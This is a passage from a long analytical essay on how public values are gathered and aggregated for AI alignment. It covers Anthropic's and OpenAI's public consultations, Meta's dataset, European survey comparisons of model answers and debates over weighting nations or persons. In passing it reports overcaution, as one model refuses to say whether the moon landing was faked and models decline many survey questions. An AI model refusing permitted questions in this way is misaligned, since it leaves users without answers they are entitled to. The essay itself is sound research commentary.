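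The sample was less representative than the table suggests. The researchers screened out people who knew nothing about generative AI, because a pilot without the screening had produced poor data. In March 2023 only 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT, so the screening may have excluded many people whom such systems would later affect.

The researchers trained two models that differed only in their constitutions, one written by Anthropic and the other based on the public's principles. About half the ideas in the public's version overlapped with Anthropic's, but the public put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities. The model trained on the public's principles was less biased in all nine categories of a standard social bias test, and it did about as well as the other model in language and mathematics. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it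 explained the scientific consensus, while the other model refused to answer.

So public input can change a model's behaviour without making the model less capable. We can't learn from the experiment how the public would handle conflicting principles, because the researchers included each principle independently and left the trade-offs to the model.

### What OpenAI did with a thousand opinions

OpenAI recruited people in 19 countries, all of whom had to be able to read English. About a third lived in the United States, so if every participant counts equally, the US has about a third of the total weight, compared with about 4% of the world's population.

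The participants ranked four possible answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects, without reading the Model Spec. A reasoning model, GPT-5 Thinking, ranked the same answers according to the Spec, and the participants agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. They disagreed mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

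The 80% agreement is hard to interpret. Much of the Spec can be read in more than one way, and OpenAI acknowledges that the ranking model had already learned from human preference data, which probably influenced how it applied the rules. Some of the agreement may come from that training rather than from the Spec.

OpenAI's researchers turned the disagreements into proposed changes and put them through internal review. The company adopted some, postponed others and set aside the rest. It says it is less likely to change rules that rank higher in the Spec's hierarchy. It didn't ask the participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant.

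In *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, OpenAI had already mentioned pilot studies with around 1,000 people, and *Our approach to the Model Spec* names collective alignment as a form of public feedback the company is investing in. The most detailed follow-up so far, *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), uses the same participants and publishes the criteria by which they judged the answers, such as "give a factual reply only". For each prompt, participants rated six ready-made criteria from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this), and could write and rate their own.

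To score a new answer, the researchers add up the criteria that it meets. Each criterion counts in proportion to

average rating × (number of people who rated it)^0.25

This resembles the family of weights between equal nations and equal persons, with an exponent of 0.25. A criterion with 16 raters counts twice as much as one with the same average rating from a single person. But since 16 people share that influence, each has an eighth of the influence of someone who writes in a criterion that nobody else rates. The researchers wanted well-supported criteria to count for more, with diminishing returns, and they don't claim their formula is the best.

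They also made a short version that keeps up to four highly rated and compatible criteria per prompt. This can remove religious considerations. For a prompt about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, the full list includes one criterion that the response give the Islamic context explaining why people there accept the practice, and another that it leave out moral or religious commentary unless the user wants it. The short version omits both but keeps a criterion about gender equality.

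Another prompt comes from a parent who wants help talking to a child "about our beliefs on being gay". The short version requires the answer to be neutral in tone and free of personal opinions, but also to affirm that same-sex relationships are as morally legitimate as heterosexual ones. These requirements seem hard to reconcile for a parent whose church teaches otherwise. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the short version often reflects the dominant perspectives among their participants.

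When they tested the scores on new pairs of answers, individual participants preferred the higher-scoring answer a little over 60% of the time, while the scores matched the crowd's average ranking about 75% of the time. A consensus can evidently describe a crowd fairly well but be a poor guide to what its individual members want.

### Choosing from a narrow menu

The results of consultation also depend on which answers people can choose from. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user who tells a chatbot that he is struggling with a loss. Some people would prefer an answer that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. If a model generates four secular answers for raters to compare, nobody can express a preference for a religious one, however carefully the company has chosen the raters.

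The researchers surveyed nationally representative samples in five countries to find out how common this is. Participants saw everyday requests, each with three answers the researchers had prepared and one ordinary answer from a Llama model. For most requests, the prepared answers differed along one of two dimensions drawn from research on the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional and religious values to "secular-rational" ones, and the other from "survival" values, which stress economic and physical security, to "self-expression" values, which stress individual autonomy.

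People's choices varied widely within every country, but when the researchers gave the same requests to 21 models in English, almost all of the answers leaned towards secular-rational and self-expression values. These answers matched only 41% of people's preferences. The tendency was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models shifted towards traditional and survival values. The exact percentages are uncertain because GPT-4o classified the answers and agreed with the researchers' own labels in 80% to 91% of cases, but errors of that size can't explain such a one-sided pattern.

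When a model wrote four answers independently, the set included at least one traditional answer only 15% of the time, averaged across models. When the researchers instead told a single model to write four answers "that represent diverse values", the share rose to 60%. They then trained models on such sets, and these models learned all four kinds of values much better. These models beat the original models in roughly 70% to 90% of comparisons, while models trained on ordinary sets did little better than chance. GPT-4o both picked the preferred answers and judged the results, so the training experiments show that models can learn the preferences, but not that real users were happier.

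Meta used this method to collect the Community Alignment dataset, which contains 233,319 comparisons, two thirds of them in languages other than English, by 3,603 paid annotators. The figure of 15,000 participants sometimes given for the dataset is the number in the survey. The dataset doesn't combine the annotators' choices into a consensus, so whoever trains a model on it has to choose how to weight them. If each comparison counts equally, an annotator who completed 100 has ten times the influence of one who completed 10.

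### Global samples and religious forums

Global Dialogues has the widest geographical range of these exercises, but its organisers' figures differ. The Collective Intelligence Project counts seven rounds with more than 6,000 people in the index, while its *Democracy and AI* reports six dialogues in 2025 with over 10,000. In a reply to a reader, the organisation described one round as a stratified sample of 1,000 people from around 70 countries.

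That averages about 14 people per country, which may be enough to estimate world opinion but not the views of minorities within countries. The organisation's *Global Dialogues Challenge* stresses that participants have distinct religions as well as languages and cultures. But a sample of 1,000 that exactly mirrored the world's population would contain about 41 Buddhists and two Jews.

The organisers say that their way of combining answers captures both majority signals and minority concerns, and that institutions use the results in decisions about policy and deployment. Their own report that institutions use the results is much weaker evidence than Anthropic's, which came from training two models and comparing them.

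Religious leaders have also begun to discuss AI with people who build it. *AI & Religion*, from ICRD, an organisation that works on religion and diplomacy, reports on a multi-faith forum in November 2025 where faith leaders, technologists and scholars worked through scenarios and planned next steps. Such meetings can bring out the reasons behind a tradition's views, which votes and ratings usually miss. But the people who attend are not a representative sample of believers, so Okin's worry about who speaks for a group applies to them. Developers are also free to ignore a forum's recommendations.

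### Which Europeans the models match

A model has values of some kind whether or not its developer consulted anyone, and researchers can compare its answers with those of a population. *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, by Wightman, Bied and De Bie of Ghent University (2026), is the broadest recent test in Europe. It uses the answers that 50,116 people in 29 European countries and Israel gave to the European Social Survey of 2023–2024. The researchers put the same 47 questions to ten commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and DeepSeek. Each model answered each question 20 times, and the researchers used its most frequent answer.

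For each question, a person's match with a model is

1 − |person's answer − model's answer| / number of possible answers

If a person answers 2 on a scale from 1 to 5 and the model answers 5, the match is 1 − 3/5 = 0.4. A person's score is the average match over the questions that every model answered.

All ten models matched some groups better than others, and the pattern was similar across models. These are the differences in average score:

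| Groups compared | Difference |
|---|---|
| Swedes (best-matched country) and Bulgarians (worst-matched) | 0.090 |
| Protestants and Muslims | 0.051 |
| People who feel best and worst about their household income | 0.039 |
| Women and men | 0.010 |

People with more education, higher incomes or more prestigious jobs had higher scores, and more religious people had lower ones. Catholics scored below Protestants. Muslims scored further below the average than any other social group in the study, though Eastern Orthodox Christians scored about as low.

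The differences are modest. On a scale from 0 to 10, the gap between Protestants and Muslims corresponds to about half a point per question, and the gap between Swedes and Bulgarians to about one point. But these are averages over many subjects, from trust in the United Nations to climate change, and the gaps could be much larger on a few of them. Wightman and colleagues suspect that questions about gender equality and gay people account for some of the religious gap, because most models either refuse to answer them or support equal rights.

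The study may understate the gap because the researchers left out eight questions that at least one model never answered. Most of these dealt with controversial subjects or particular institutions. On the full list of questions, Claude Opus 4.7 refused to answer about a fifth of the time.

A high score also doesn't necessarily mean that a model shares people's views. Suppose five people answer 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. A model that always answers 3 scores 0.76 on average, and one that always answers 5 scores 0.60. Opus 4.7, which had the highest overall score (0.745), is one of two models that tended to choose the middle of the scale. Comparisons between groups are therefore more informative than comparisons between models.

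### Country or religion?

Protestants are concentrated in northern Europe and Orthodox Christians in the east and south-east, so the religious gap could partly reflect where people live, and it's impossible to tell how much from the group averages. The researchers did test whether countries differ only because their inhabitants differ in religion, education, income and other characteristics. When they reweighted each country's respondents to give all countries roughly the same mix of these characteristics, the differences between countries barely shrank. For Claude Opus 4.6, for example, the standard deviation of the country averages fell from 0.0315 to 0.0294.

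They also calculated how well one can predict a person's score. Country alone explains from 7.3% of the variation (for Mistral's large model) to 27.8% (for Opus 4.6). A set of 15 social characteristics, including religion, explains about as much or slightly less. Together, country and these characteristics explain between 27.8% and 42.8%, depending on the model, which leaves most of the variation unexplained. A developer who corrected the average scores for Bulgaria and for Muslims would therefore still serve many Bulgarians and many Muslims badly.

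How much country matters also depends on what counts as a value. Twenty-one of the questions describe a person with some general aim in life and ask how similar the respondent is. On these, country explains much less for most of the models than it does when the questions include practical issues such as adoption by gay couples. A benchmark limited to general aims would miss disagreements about such issues.

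The models answered only in English, and only multiple-choice questions. What a model does when a user asks for advice may be different.

### From American polls to the world map

In an early study, *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), Shibani Santurkar and colleagues compared nine older models' answers to Pew's poll questions with those of Americans. Training on human ratings had moved the models towards the views of liberal, educated and well-off people. The models poorly matched the views of people over 65 and widowed people. Esin Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic extended the comparison to many countries in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (2023). Their model's answers were closest to those of people in the United States and some European and South American countries. Telling it to answer as someone from a particular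 country changed its answers, but sometimes towards stereotypes.

Newer models still show this tendency. Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*, asked Gemma 4, an open model from Google, to answer World Values Survey questions as a typical human being. They placed its answers on a map with the same two dimensions that Meta's researchers used, and the "typical human" resembled a Catholic European. When they asked the model to answer as an average person from another country, its answers moved towards that country's position but didn't reach it.

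Abels and colleagues turned the answers of real survey respondents into short descriptions of each person's values, then had the models answer other questions as that person. This reduced errors across most models and countries, with the largest improvement for countries that the models had represented badly, such as Ghana. The bias seems to lie mainly in the models' default behavior rather than their abilities, which agrees with Meta's finding that one instruction was enough to produce more varied answers.

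Describing people by their demographics works less well. *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (2026) tested whether two models could predict real European respondents' answers from their backgrounds. Within countries, the predictions were almost unrelated to individuals' actual answers. The models were small and fairly old (Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1, with 7 and 8 billion parameters), so larger ones may do better. Still, a developer who replaced a consultation with simulated citizens would risk getting national stereotypes instead of individuals' views.

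### The weights inside a benchmark

All of these studies reduce thousands of answers to a few numbers, which requires weighting people. Wightman and colleagues chose not to weight by population, so that respondents from large countries would not drive the results. Their overall averages count each country roughly by its number of respondents. This is reasonable for a study of how countries differ, but it is much closer to weighting nations equally than to weighting persons equally.

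The simulation study used 685 respondents from each country, which gives every nation the same weight in any pooled result. In the ten-country average that Abels and colleagues report, Iceland counts for as much as Japan, which has about 300 times as many people. The seven most populous countries, with half of the world's inhabitants, have no weight. The researchers had good reason to choose nine countries at the edges of the cultural map, because they wanted difficult test cases, and they also included the United Kingdom. But the average does not measure how well a model represents humanity.

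The choice of weights can decide which model wins. Suppose two models have the following average matches in the three countries from the earlier example:

| Model | 80 million people | 15 million | 5 million | Average, equal nations | Average, by population |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.620 | 0.678 |
| Y | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.660 | 0.645 |

Model Y represents people better if nations count equally, but model X represents them better if persons count equally. A developer could truthfully advertise either as more representative.

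A benchmark also builds in a choice of exponent. The Ghent score depends on the absolute distance between two answers, so a model scores highest by giving a population's median answer, which is the consensus at p = 1. If developers trained their models to do well on such a test, they would be aligning them, perhaps without noticing, with a consensus value system whose weights and exponent some researchers had picked for a different purpose.

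One way to avoid the problem is to publish a separate result for every country instead of an average. *Measuring the Machine* (Johnson 2026) does this for PaLM, a Google model from 2022. PaLM's answers on whether one would object to homosexual neighbours were closest to those of Russia and Vietnam and furthest from those of the Netherlands. This is one question and an obsolete model, so it hardly contradicts the newer evidence of a Western tendency, but it illustrates how much an average over many questions can conceal. Separate results still treat nations as the units, so a Dutch Muslim would be represented only within the Dutch figure.

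Johnson also warns that a benchmark partly creates what it measures. One of her examples is the question of how important religion is in one's life, which is also the basis of the religious shares in the European study of 34 countries. She asked PaLM how important religion was, how unimportant it was, and both in either order, to show how sensitive its answers were to wording. The Ghent researchers count not varying their prompts as a limitation, though they point to earlier work in which similar models answered such questions fairly consistently.

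### Resembling people is not the same as being accountable to them

A model with a low score for Muslims is not necessarily unfair to them, and one with equal scores for everyone is not necessarily justified. Participants in the European Social Survey were answering questions about themselves, not instructing a chatbot, but the Americans in Anthropic's experiment knew that their votes would produce rules for one.

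That experiment is the best evidence that consulting the public doesn't necessarily make a model resemble the public. The researchers gave both of their models the test that Santurkar and colleagues had developed from American polls. The model trained on the public's principles matched Americans' political opinions less well than the model trained on Anthropic's, by two to three percentage points, in every group from very conservative to very liberal. The researchers think this is because the public had asked for impartiality, so the model more often declined to take a side. Many people apparently don't want a chatbot to share their opinions, so a developer who trained only for resemblance would have gone against their request.

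Whether a gap is a fault depends on what closing it would involve. A grieving believer who is offered only secular comfort gets worse service, and nobody else loses anything if the chatbot learns to draw on his faith. The survey's question about whether gay couples should have the same right to adopt is different. A developer could raise a model's score among religious Europeans by making it less supportive of that right, but gay couples who use the model would be worse off, and the score can't be used to determine whether the change would be right.

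A close match can even be a bad sign. In the simulation by Tomašev and colleagues, people's trust in an assistant depends only on how closely its picture of their values matches the values they hold. Someone may therefore keep relying on an assistant that agrees with her while both lose touch with changed circumstances, which the researchers call a trust trap. This is only a simulated result, but it is plausible enough to count against treating agreement as the goal.

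A low score is still a good reason to investigate. When models best match educated, wealthy and secular people, who are also the most likely to work for AI companies, it is fair to ask whether anyone else had a say. The remedy is to ask the people concerned what they want from the model and tell them what the developer did with their answers. OpenAI did part of this when it published the data from its consultation and admitted that a process with so many automated steps may not be legitimate enough. But the participants were a thousand volunteers who could read English. Everyone outside the sample still has a claim to be consulted, even if the model's answers happen to match their views.

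## Several consensuses, a fixed floor, or a vote on the rule

A developer who has consulted the public still needs a rule for combining the answers, and people can object to any rule. Some researchers therefore try to avoid relying on one contested consensus by computing several, setting standards that no consensus may override, or asking people which rule they prefer.

### Agreements that units can refuse

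Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues' method lets units join only agreements they can tolerate. Each unit, which may be a person or a country, has a value system and two tolerances, one for its ranking of values and one for its judgements of actions. The method links any two units whose differences are smaller than both units' tolerances. It then repeatedly moves each unit a little towards the units linked to it and a little back towards its original values. After every step, it removes links between units that have moved too far apart and adds links between units that have come close enough. Units that stay connected, directly or through others, end up sharing one value system.

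The researchers tried this on 36 European countries and on 876 residents of Súdwest-Fryslân. For the countries, they used the same questions about religion, divorce and homosexual parents as the earlier study.

| Tolerance | Groups of countries | Average difference in judgements between countries in a group | Groups of Dutch residents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower quartile | 11 | 0.10 | 45 |
| Median | 2 | 0.52 | 8 |
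| Upper quartile | 1 | 0.84 | 3 |
| Maximum | – | – | 1 |

They took the tolerances from the data rather than asking anyone how much disagreement was acceptable. Every country got the same tolerance, although the method allows individual ones. At the lower quartile, for example, a quarter of all pairs of countries are closer together than the tolerance. Whoever picks the quartile therefore decides whether Europe has one, two or eleven consensuses.

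With the median tolerance, one group contains mostly eastern countries, plus Italy and Portugal, and the other contains mostly western ones. The table gives each group's agreed judgements on the scale from −1 to 1. The paper appears to mix up the group labels, so the table corrects them.

| Group | Homosexual parents, religious people | Homosexual parents, non-religious people | Divorce, religious people | Divorce, non-religious people |
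|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly eastern | −0.62 | −0.38 | −0.37 | 0.15 |
| Mostly western | 0.11 | 0.32 | 0.23 | 0.54 |

The two groups are far apart, so a single compromise would suit many countries badly. Two consensuses don't suit everyone either. In the earlier study's country scores, religious Portuguese judge homosexual parents at 0.11, the same as the western figure, yet Portugal belongs to the group whose figure is −0.62. This is probably because Portugal has a high share of religious people, and linked countries must be close on the ranking of values as well as on the judgements.

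A unit can even end up outside its own tolerance. Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues define a valid agreement as one that every member can tolerate, but their computer compares only the current positions of linked units. Suppose four units judge an action at 0.20, 0.38, 0.56 and 0.74, agree on everything else, and have a tolerance of 0.2. Each is within 0.18 of its nearest neighbours, so all four can move together and settle at the mean, 0.47. The two outer units are then 0.27 from where they started, which exceeds their tolerance.

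### Weights inside the groups

Nations are still the units, so the 20% of Poles who find religion unimportant get whatever agreement Poland joins. The method also contains weights that are easy to overlook. It assumes that a unit loses more from a changed judgement if it ranks the value concerned highly. If a share r of a country's people find religion important, the pull of its religious judgement on the group's agreement is proportional to

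1 / (1 − r)²

When all 36 countries form one group, Georgia (r = 0.94) has about 11 times as much influence on the religious judgement of divorce as Poland (r = 0.80), and about 160 times as much as Denmark (r = 0.24). One could defend giving more influence to units that care more, but it's hard to defend these particular ratios, which grow without limit as r approaches 1.

The researchers report that units are much better off with several agreements than with the single consensus of Lera-Leri and colleagues. This result is almost guaranteed, because they measure a unit's benefit by how close it is to its group's agreement. Every unit would get a perfect score if it had its own group.

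Still, grouping can make the dispute about weights less important. In the earlier example of three countries, 62.5%, 40% and 20% of people would let doctors help terminally ill patients to die. With a tolerance of 25 percentage points, the three countries form one group. The answer is no if nations count equally and yes if persons do. With a tolerance of 21 points, the largest country forms its own group and answers yes. The two smaller countries have a combined figure of 30% or 35%, depending on the weights, so their answer is no either way.

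*Finding Our Moral Values* (Abia Alonso, Serramia and Alonso, 2025) suggests dividing the disputed value instead of the people. "Security" could be split into "personal security" for people who want to own guns and "public security" for people who want to restrict them. That would make a consensus easier to interpret, but people would still disagree about which kind of security comes first.

Many decisions can't be divided among groups. The eight groups of Dutch residents disagree sharply about energy policy, and one ranks becoming a supplier of sustainable energy for the whole country first while another ranks it last. Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues suggest different policies for areas where one group dominates, but whether to become a national supplier is a single decision for the whole municipality. Somebody would have to combine the eight agreements and decide whether a tiny group counts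 as much as a large one. A group can be as small as one person, as many of the 45 groups were with the tightest tolerance.

### Models that give more than one answer

A model can also reflect disagreement in its answers. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, distinguish three kinds of pluralism:

- An Overton pluralistic model presents all the reasonable answers to a question. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time.
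- A steerable model answers faithfully from a perspective that someone specifies, such as a religion or a philosophy.
- A distributional model gives each answer as often as a chosen population does.

An Overton pluralistic model would explain the positions for and against when asked whether doctors may help patients to die. A steerable model could answer as a Catholic would. A distributional model might say yes in 57% of conversations and no in the rest. That would be useful for predicting survey results but not for advising a patient.

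The distributional case also requires a choice of weights. In the three-country example, the model should say yes 57% of the time with population weights but only 40.8% of the time with equal weights. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, a survey of 70 works, point out that population weights show how common a view is only if the groups don't overlap and together cover everyone. With equal weights, a group can again gain influence by splitting in two.

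A good overall match can also hide serious errors. In Wu and Bodhwani's hypothetical case, 80% of one group and 20% of an equally large group prefer option A. A model that swaps the two percentages still matches the overall figure of 50% but misrepresents both groups.

Training can bring a model's spread of answers closer to a population's. Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, trained a small Llama model, with one billion parameters, on American opinion polls. The average distance between its answers and the public's fell from 0.22 to 0.13 on questions it had not seen in training. But whether training on one topic helped with another depended on how closely the two were related. One strange side effect was that a version trained on answers from the game show *Family Feud* lost its ability to write creatively. Larger models may behave differently.

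An Overton pluralistic model, which presents every reasonable view, can still depend on how people are weighted, because someone has to decide which views are reasonable. Sorensen and colleagues suggest, among other options, requiring a minimum level of public support, but the result then depends on whose support counts. A view held by every Tuvaluan and nobody else would fail any worldwide threshold above about one in 900,000, but it would pass easily if the threshold applied to each country separately.

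Progress on such models is hard to judge. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains a single small model to present several perspectives, whereas an earlier system needed a separate model for each community and another to merge their answers. Wu and Bodhwani found only four studies that met their criteria for this kind of pluralism, and none tested coverage for particular countries or social groups.

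Steerable models are the most plausible way to avoid the problem, at least for personal advice. A believer who wants religious comfort can ask for it, and nobody needs to work out how many others want the same. Developers can adapt a model to a user or group with very little information, according to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026). It is harder to verify that the model actually applies the perspective. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) tested models that were supposed to follow an organisation's policy. In one area of decision-making, the models differed widely in how well their reasoning matched the policy, although their final decisions were about equally accurate.

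But many users never specify a perspective, so the developer has to choose a default. Some decisions also affect people other than the user. The medical chatbot, for example, can't follow every patient's view of who should see a doctor first, because it needs one rule for the whole queue.

### A fixed floor

A rule for the queue could also be unjust even if most patients supported it. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, reject aggregated preferences as the main target because of this danger. They cite estimates that about 80% of the world's children aged 2 to 14 experience violent discipline in a given month, and that about 30% of adults think physical punishment is necessary. By their count, well over two billion adults live in countries where most people reject homosexuality. A model that represented local majorities would pass on such views.

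Their alternative is a floor that no preference may override. It has four parts:

- Competence means solving the user's actual problem, measured by outcomes such as a patient's health and not by the user's approval.
- Factual accuracy means being right about the world, measured for example by how well the model's forecasts turn out.
- Honesty means not giving answers that the model's own probability estimates mark as false or misleading.
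- Lawfulness means not undermining predictable, impartial rules, for instance by fabricating evidence or arranging bribes.

Competence is the goal, and the other three limit how the model may pursue it. The model may write a persuasive sales pitch but may not invent a customer testimonial. If no answer satisfies all the limits, the model refuses.

Kazeev and Phan allow many differences above the floor. A model should adapt its language, manners and assumptions about local law. It should also adapt its advice on real trade-offs, such as individual independence against duties to one's family, as long as neither side violates the floor. A model may therefore tell someone how families in her country usually care for elderly parents, but it may not tell her that bribery is fine because everyone around her does it.

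Some of their evidence that majorities reject the floor is weak. They report that 68% of Europeans agree that bribery and connections are often the easiest way to get certain public services. People who agree with this are describing their country and may well hate the practice. Better evidence is that fewer than half of respondents in Iraq and Lebanon say that accepting a bribe on the job is never justifiable.

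### Whose floor is it?

One objection is that accuracy, competence, honesty and lawfulness are themselves modern Western values. Kazeev and Phan concede that any defence of the floor comes from some tradition, but they reply that each item has a benchmark outside people's preferences. For example, whether a forecast comes true doesn't depend on what the public would like. They add that accurate information and predictable rules help people achieve almost any goal, so people with very different values have reason to want them.

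The reply is convincing for accuracy, since a vaccine works equally well in every culture. It's weaker for the choice of these four items over others, such as kindness or loyalty, because that choice is a value judgement even if each item can be measured objectively. A society that prizes tact might accept the same definition of honesty but not want honesty to take priority over sparing a dying patient's feelings.

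A bigger problem is that the floor is too low to exclude the views that Kazeev and Phan use to argue for it. Suppose a parent asks how to spank a child in one of the more than 130 jurisdictions where this is legal. An accurate and honest model would tell her about the evidence of harm, but none of the four items clearly stops it from then answering her question. Kazeev and Phan say that safety limits on lawful but harmful answers would remain, but those limits need a further moral premise, such as a child's right not to be hit.

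The European questions raise the same difficulty. Research on children can answer the factual part of whether homosexual couples are as good parents as other couples, but whether divorce is justifiable is not a factual question. Kazeev and Phan themselves write that values such as gender roles have no external benchmark and "must be aggregated". For these values, the dispute over whether to give equal weight to nations or to persons remains open.

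A floor of human rights would exclude more, and it would protect the persecuted minorities that every system of weights can fail. But its defenders could no longer claim that it rests only on external benchmarks, so they would need another justification, perhaps the kind of shared reasons that defenders of public reason look for. Still, it seems better to protect a few basic rights openly as moral commitments than to hope that accuracy and competence will imply them.

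Someone must also write and revise the floor. Kazeev and Phan want developers to publish each version with reasons and let affected communities, researchers and regulators challenge it. The proposal is sensible but leaves open which communities count as affected and how many objections it takes to change a rule. Kazeev and Phan think the existing network of benchmarks, audits and safety institutes already governs the floor in practice, but the people in that network are experts whom nobody selected to represent the world.

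### Asking people how to aggregate

If experts shouldn't choose the aggregation rule, perhaps the people whose values it combines should. *Hierarchical Consensus Value Aggregation for Value-Aligned Multi-Agent Systems* (Trevorrow and Ajmeri, 2025) proposes a procedure that first combines people's preferences between a "utilitarian" principle (p = 1) and an "egalitarian" one (p = infinity) to find an exponent, p. The procedure then uses p to combine their values and their judgements of actions.

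The data come from the 2016 European Social Survey. Trevorrow and Ajmeri measured two values with one question each, about following traditions and about having a good time, and used support for an EU-wide social benefit scheme as the action. They averaged the answers within each country and gave every country the same weight.

The survey never asked people how to aggregate values, so the researchers used responses to the statement that in a fair society, differences in standards of living should be small. They counted agreement as egalitarian and disagreement as utilitarian. This is a poor substitute, because someone can want similar incomes and still want the majority to decide about traditions. Many utilitarians also favour smaller differences in income, since an extra euro does more good for a poor person than for a rich one.

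They compared the result with four others. A computer assigned each country's "vote" to the result closest to that country's values, so nobody actually voted. In the Borda count, each country gives 4 points to the closest result, 3 to the next, and so on down to 0.

| Method | Exponent p | Votes from 23 countries | Borda points | Median distance from a country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 1 | 4 | 27 | 0.318 |
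| Egalitarian | 10, standing in for infinity | 1 | 18 | 0.651 |
| Midway between the two results | 2.2 | 7 | 70 | 0.062 |
| Several exponents at once | – | 1 | 39 | 0.076 |
| Exponent from people's preferences | 2.5 | 10 | 76 | 0.114 |

The new procedure won both votes, but its median distance was larger than those of two competitors. The choice of rule made almost no practical difference in this case, because all five methods put support for the benefit scheme between −0.02 and 0 on a scale from −1 to 1.

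Trevorrow and Ajmeri also tested the procedure on eight invented sets of preferences between the principles, to see how well it would work in other societies. It came first only in the set where each country preferred principles that strongly favoured its own values. In the other seven, the method that goes midway between the two extreme results won with 11 to 15 of the 23 votes, although it ignores people's views on the principles. By this measure, asking people about the rule helps mainly when they choose it out of self-interest.

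A defender can answer that the measure is unfair because it is based only on whether the outcome matches people's values. Someone may also care about the fairness of the rule itself and accept a worse outcome to get a fair rule. That is a good reason to ask people about rules, but the survey data can't show whether people have this preference.

The step from preferences to an exponent is also puzzling because, as described, it doesn't depend on which principle people prefer. The computer combines the preferences with p = 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and so on until the result barely changes. It then averages the results and adopts the exponent whose result is nearest to the average. If every country swapped its levels of support for the two principles, every result would be mirrored, and the computer would choose the same exponent. If all countries were equally strong egalitarians, every exponent would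 give the same result, and the computer would stop near p = 1, the utilitarian end.

### The vote on the rule needs a rule

Trevorrow and Ajmeri needed an exponent before they could combine preferences about the exponent. They tried to stay neutral by averaging over many exponents, but they had to decide where to stop, and they acknowledge that stopping earlier would favour lower exponents. They also needed units and weights, and chose countries with equal weight. A vote on those choices would require its own units and weights.

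This regress matters because different rules can each win a vote held under their own terms. In the three-country example, suppose everyone in the largest country wants to weight persons equally, and everyone in the two small ones wants to weight nations equally. Weighting persons equally wins by 80 million to 20 million if each person has one vote, but weighting nations equally wins by two to one if each nation has one vote. Each side can say that a fair vote supports it. The boundary problem has the same structure, except that the dispute is over who may vote rather than how much each vote counts.

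No calculation can end such a regress, so people can stop only at something they have independent reason to accept. There are at least three candidates.

### Choosing behind a veil of ignorance

Rawls's original position puts people behind a veil of ignorance, which would remove self-interest from a vote on the rule. Trevorrow and Ajmeri assume that the survey's respondents answered from behind such a veil, which lets them set aside the possibility that people misstated their principles to help their own side. But the respondents knew how rich they were, and a wealthy person who rejects similar living standards may be worried about her taxes. The researchers could have checked whether the answers vary with income, but they don't report doing so.

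Even a perfect veil wouldn't settle the weights, because we would still face Rawls's choice between representing citizens and representing peoples, and each option gives different odds. If someone behind the veil is equally likely to be any of the 100 million people in the example, she has a 57% chance of turning out to support assisted dying. If she is equally likely to be assigned to any of the three countries, and then to be anyone in that country, the chance is 40.8%.

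The veil doesn't settle the exponent either. The economist John Harsanyi argued that a person behind the veil would choose the arrangement with the highest average welfare. Rawls thought she would protect herself against the worst outcome. They disagree largely about how much risk it is reasonable to take, and not knowing who she is doesn't tell her that.

The veil is more useful for eliminating bad rules. Nobody behind it would agree that a country should count for more because a foundation paid for extra interviews there, or because its government reported exaggerated scores.

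### Leaving it to existing institutions

People rarely agree on the ideal voting system, yet they mostly accept the results of the one they have. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) argue in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* that societies don't need shared goals to stay stable, because they have ways of resolving conflicts among people who continue to disagree. On this view, a developer needs a rule from an institution whose decisions people generally accept, even if not everyone endorses the rule itself.

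This is a good answer for the medical chatbot in one country's public clinics. Parliament can set priorities for the queue, courts can protect individual patients, and voters can replace the people who made the rules. The regress stops because these institutions already have authority, though they may have gained it through wars and compromises that are hard to justify in principle.

For a model used worldwide, choosing the institution largely means choosing the weights. The UN General Assembly gives each state one vote, while the Council of the EU counts both states and people. No elected world parliament exists. Many national governments are dictatorships, and their approval of a rule is little evidence that their citizens would accept it.

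Smaller institutions can be unrepresentative too. Abia Alonso and colleagues cite the 2023 participatory budget in Paris, where only about 6.5% of residents voted on how to spend part of the city's money. Studies of such votes find that low turnout benefits wealthier citizens. The researchers suggest that a town without money for surveys could ask a citizen panel to discuss its values and draft a shared list. A panel can uncover reasons that a survey misses, but its members may push one another towards agreement or extremes. Selecting the members also raises the question of who is represented.

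### Publishing every result

A developer can also compute the consensus under several reasonable rules and publish all the results. This shows where the regress affects the answer, though it doesn't stop the regress. In the study of 34 countries, a developer could rely on the positive judgement of divorce without settling whether to weight nations or persons equally. On homosexual parents, any single answer would depend on a disputed rule, and the developer would have to say which rule and defend it.

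A company that publishes results under several weightings could leave out one whose result it disliked, so it should fix the list before it sees the answers. The list would still reflect the company's choices, and critics will want to add to it. If a survey includes no Greeks, every weighting leaves them out, and agreement among the weightings can't make up for that. And if every weighting supports something cruel, publishing the results doesn't make it acceptable, which is another reason to keep a floor of basic rights.

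When the rules disagree, a chatbot can often explain the dispute and let users adjust its answers to their own values. The medical chatbot can't do that with its queue, so the developer has to apply one rule and should take it from an institution that patients can hold to account.
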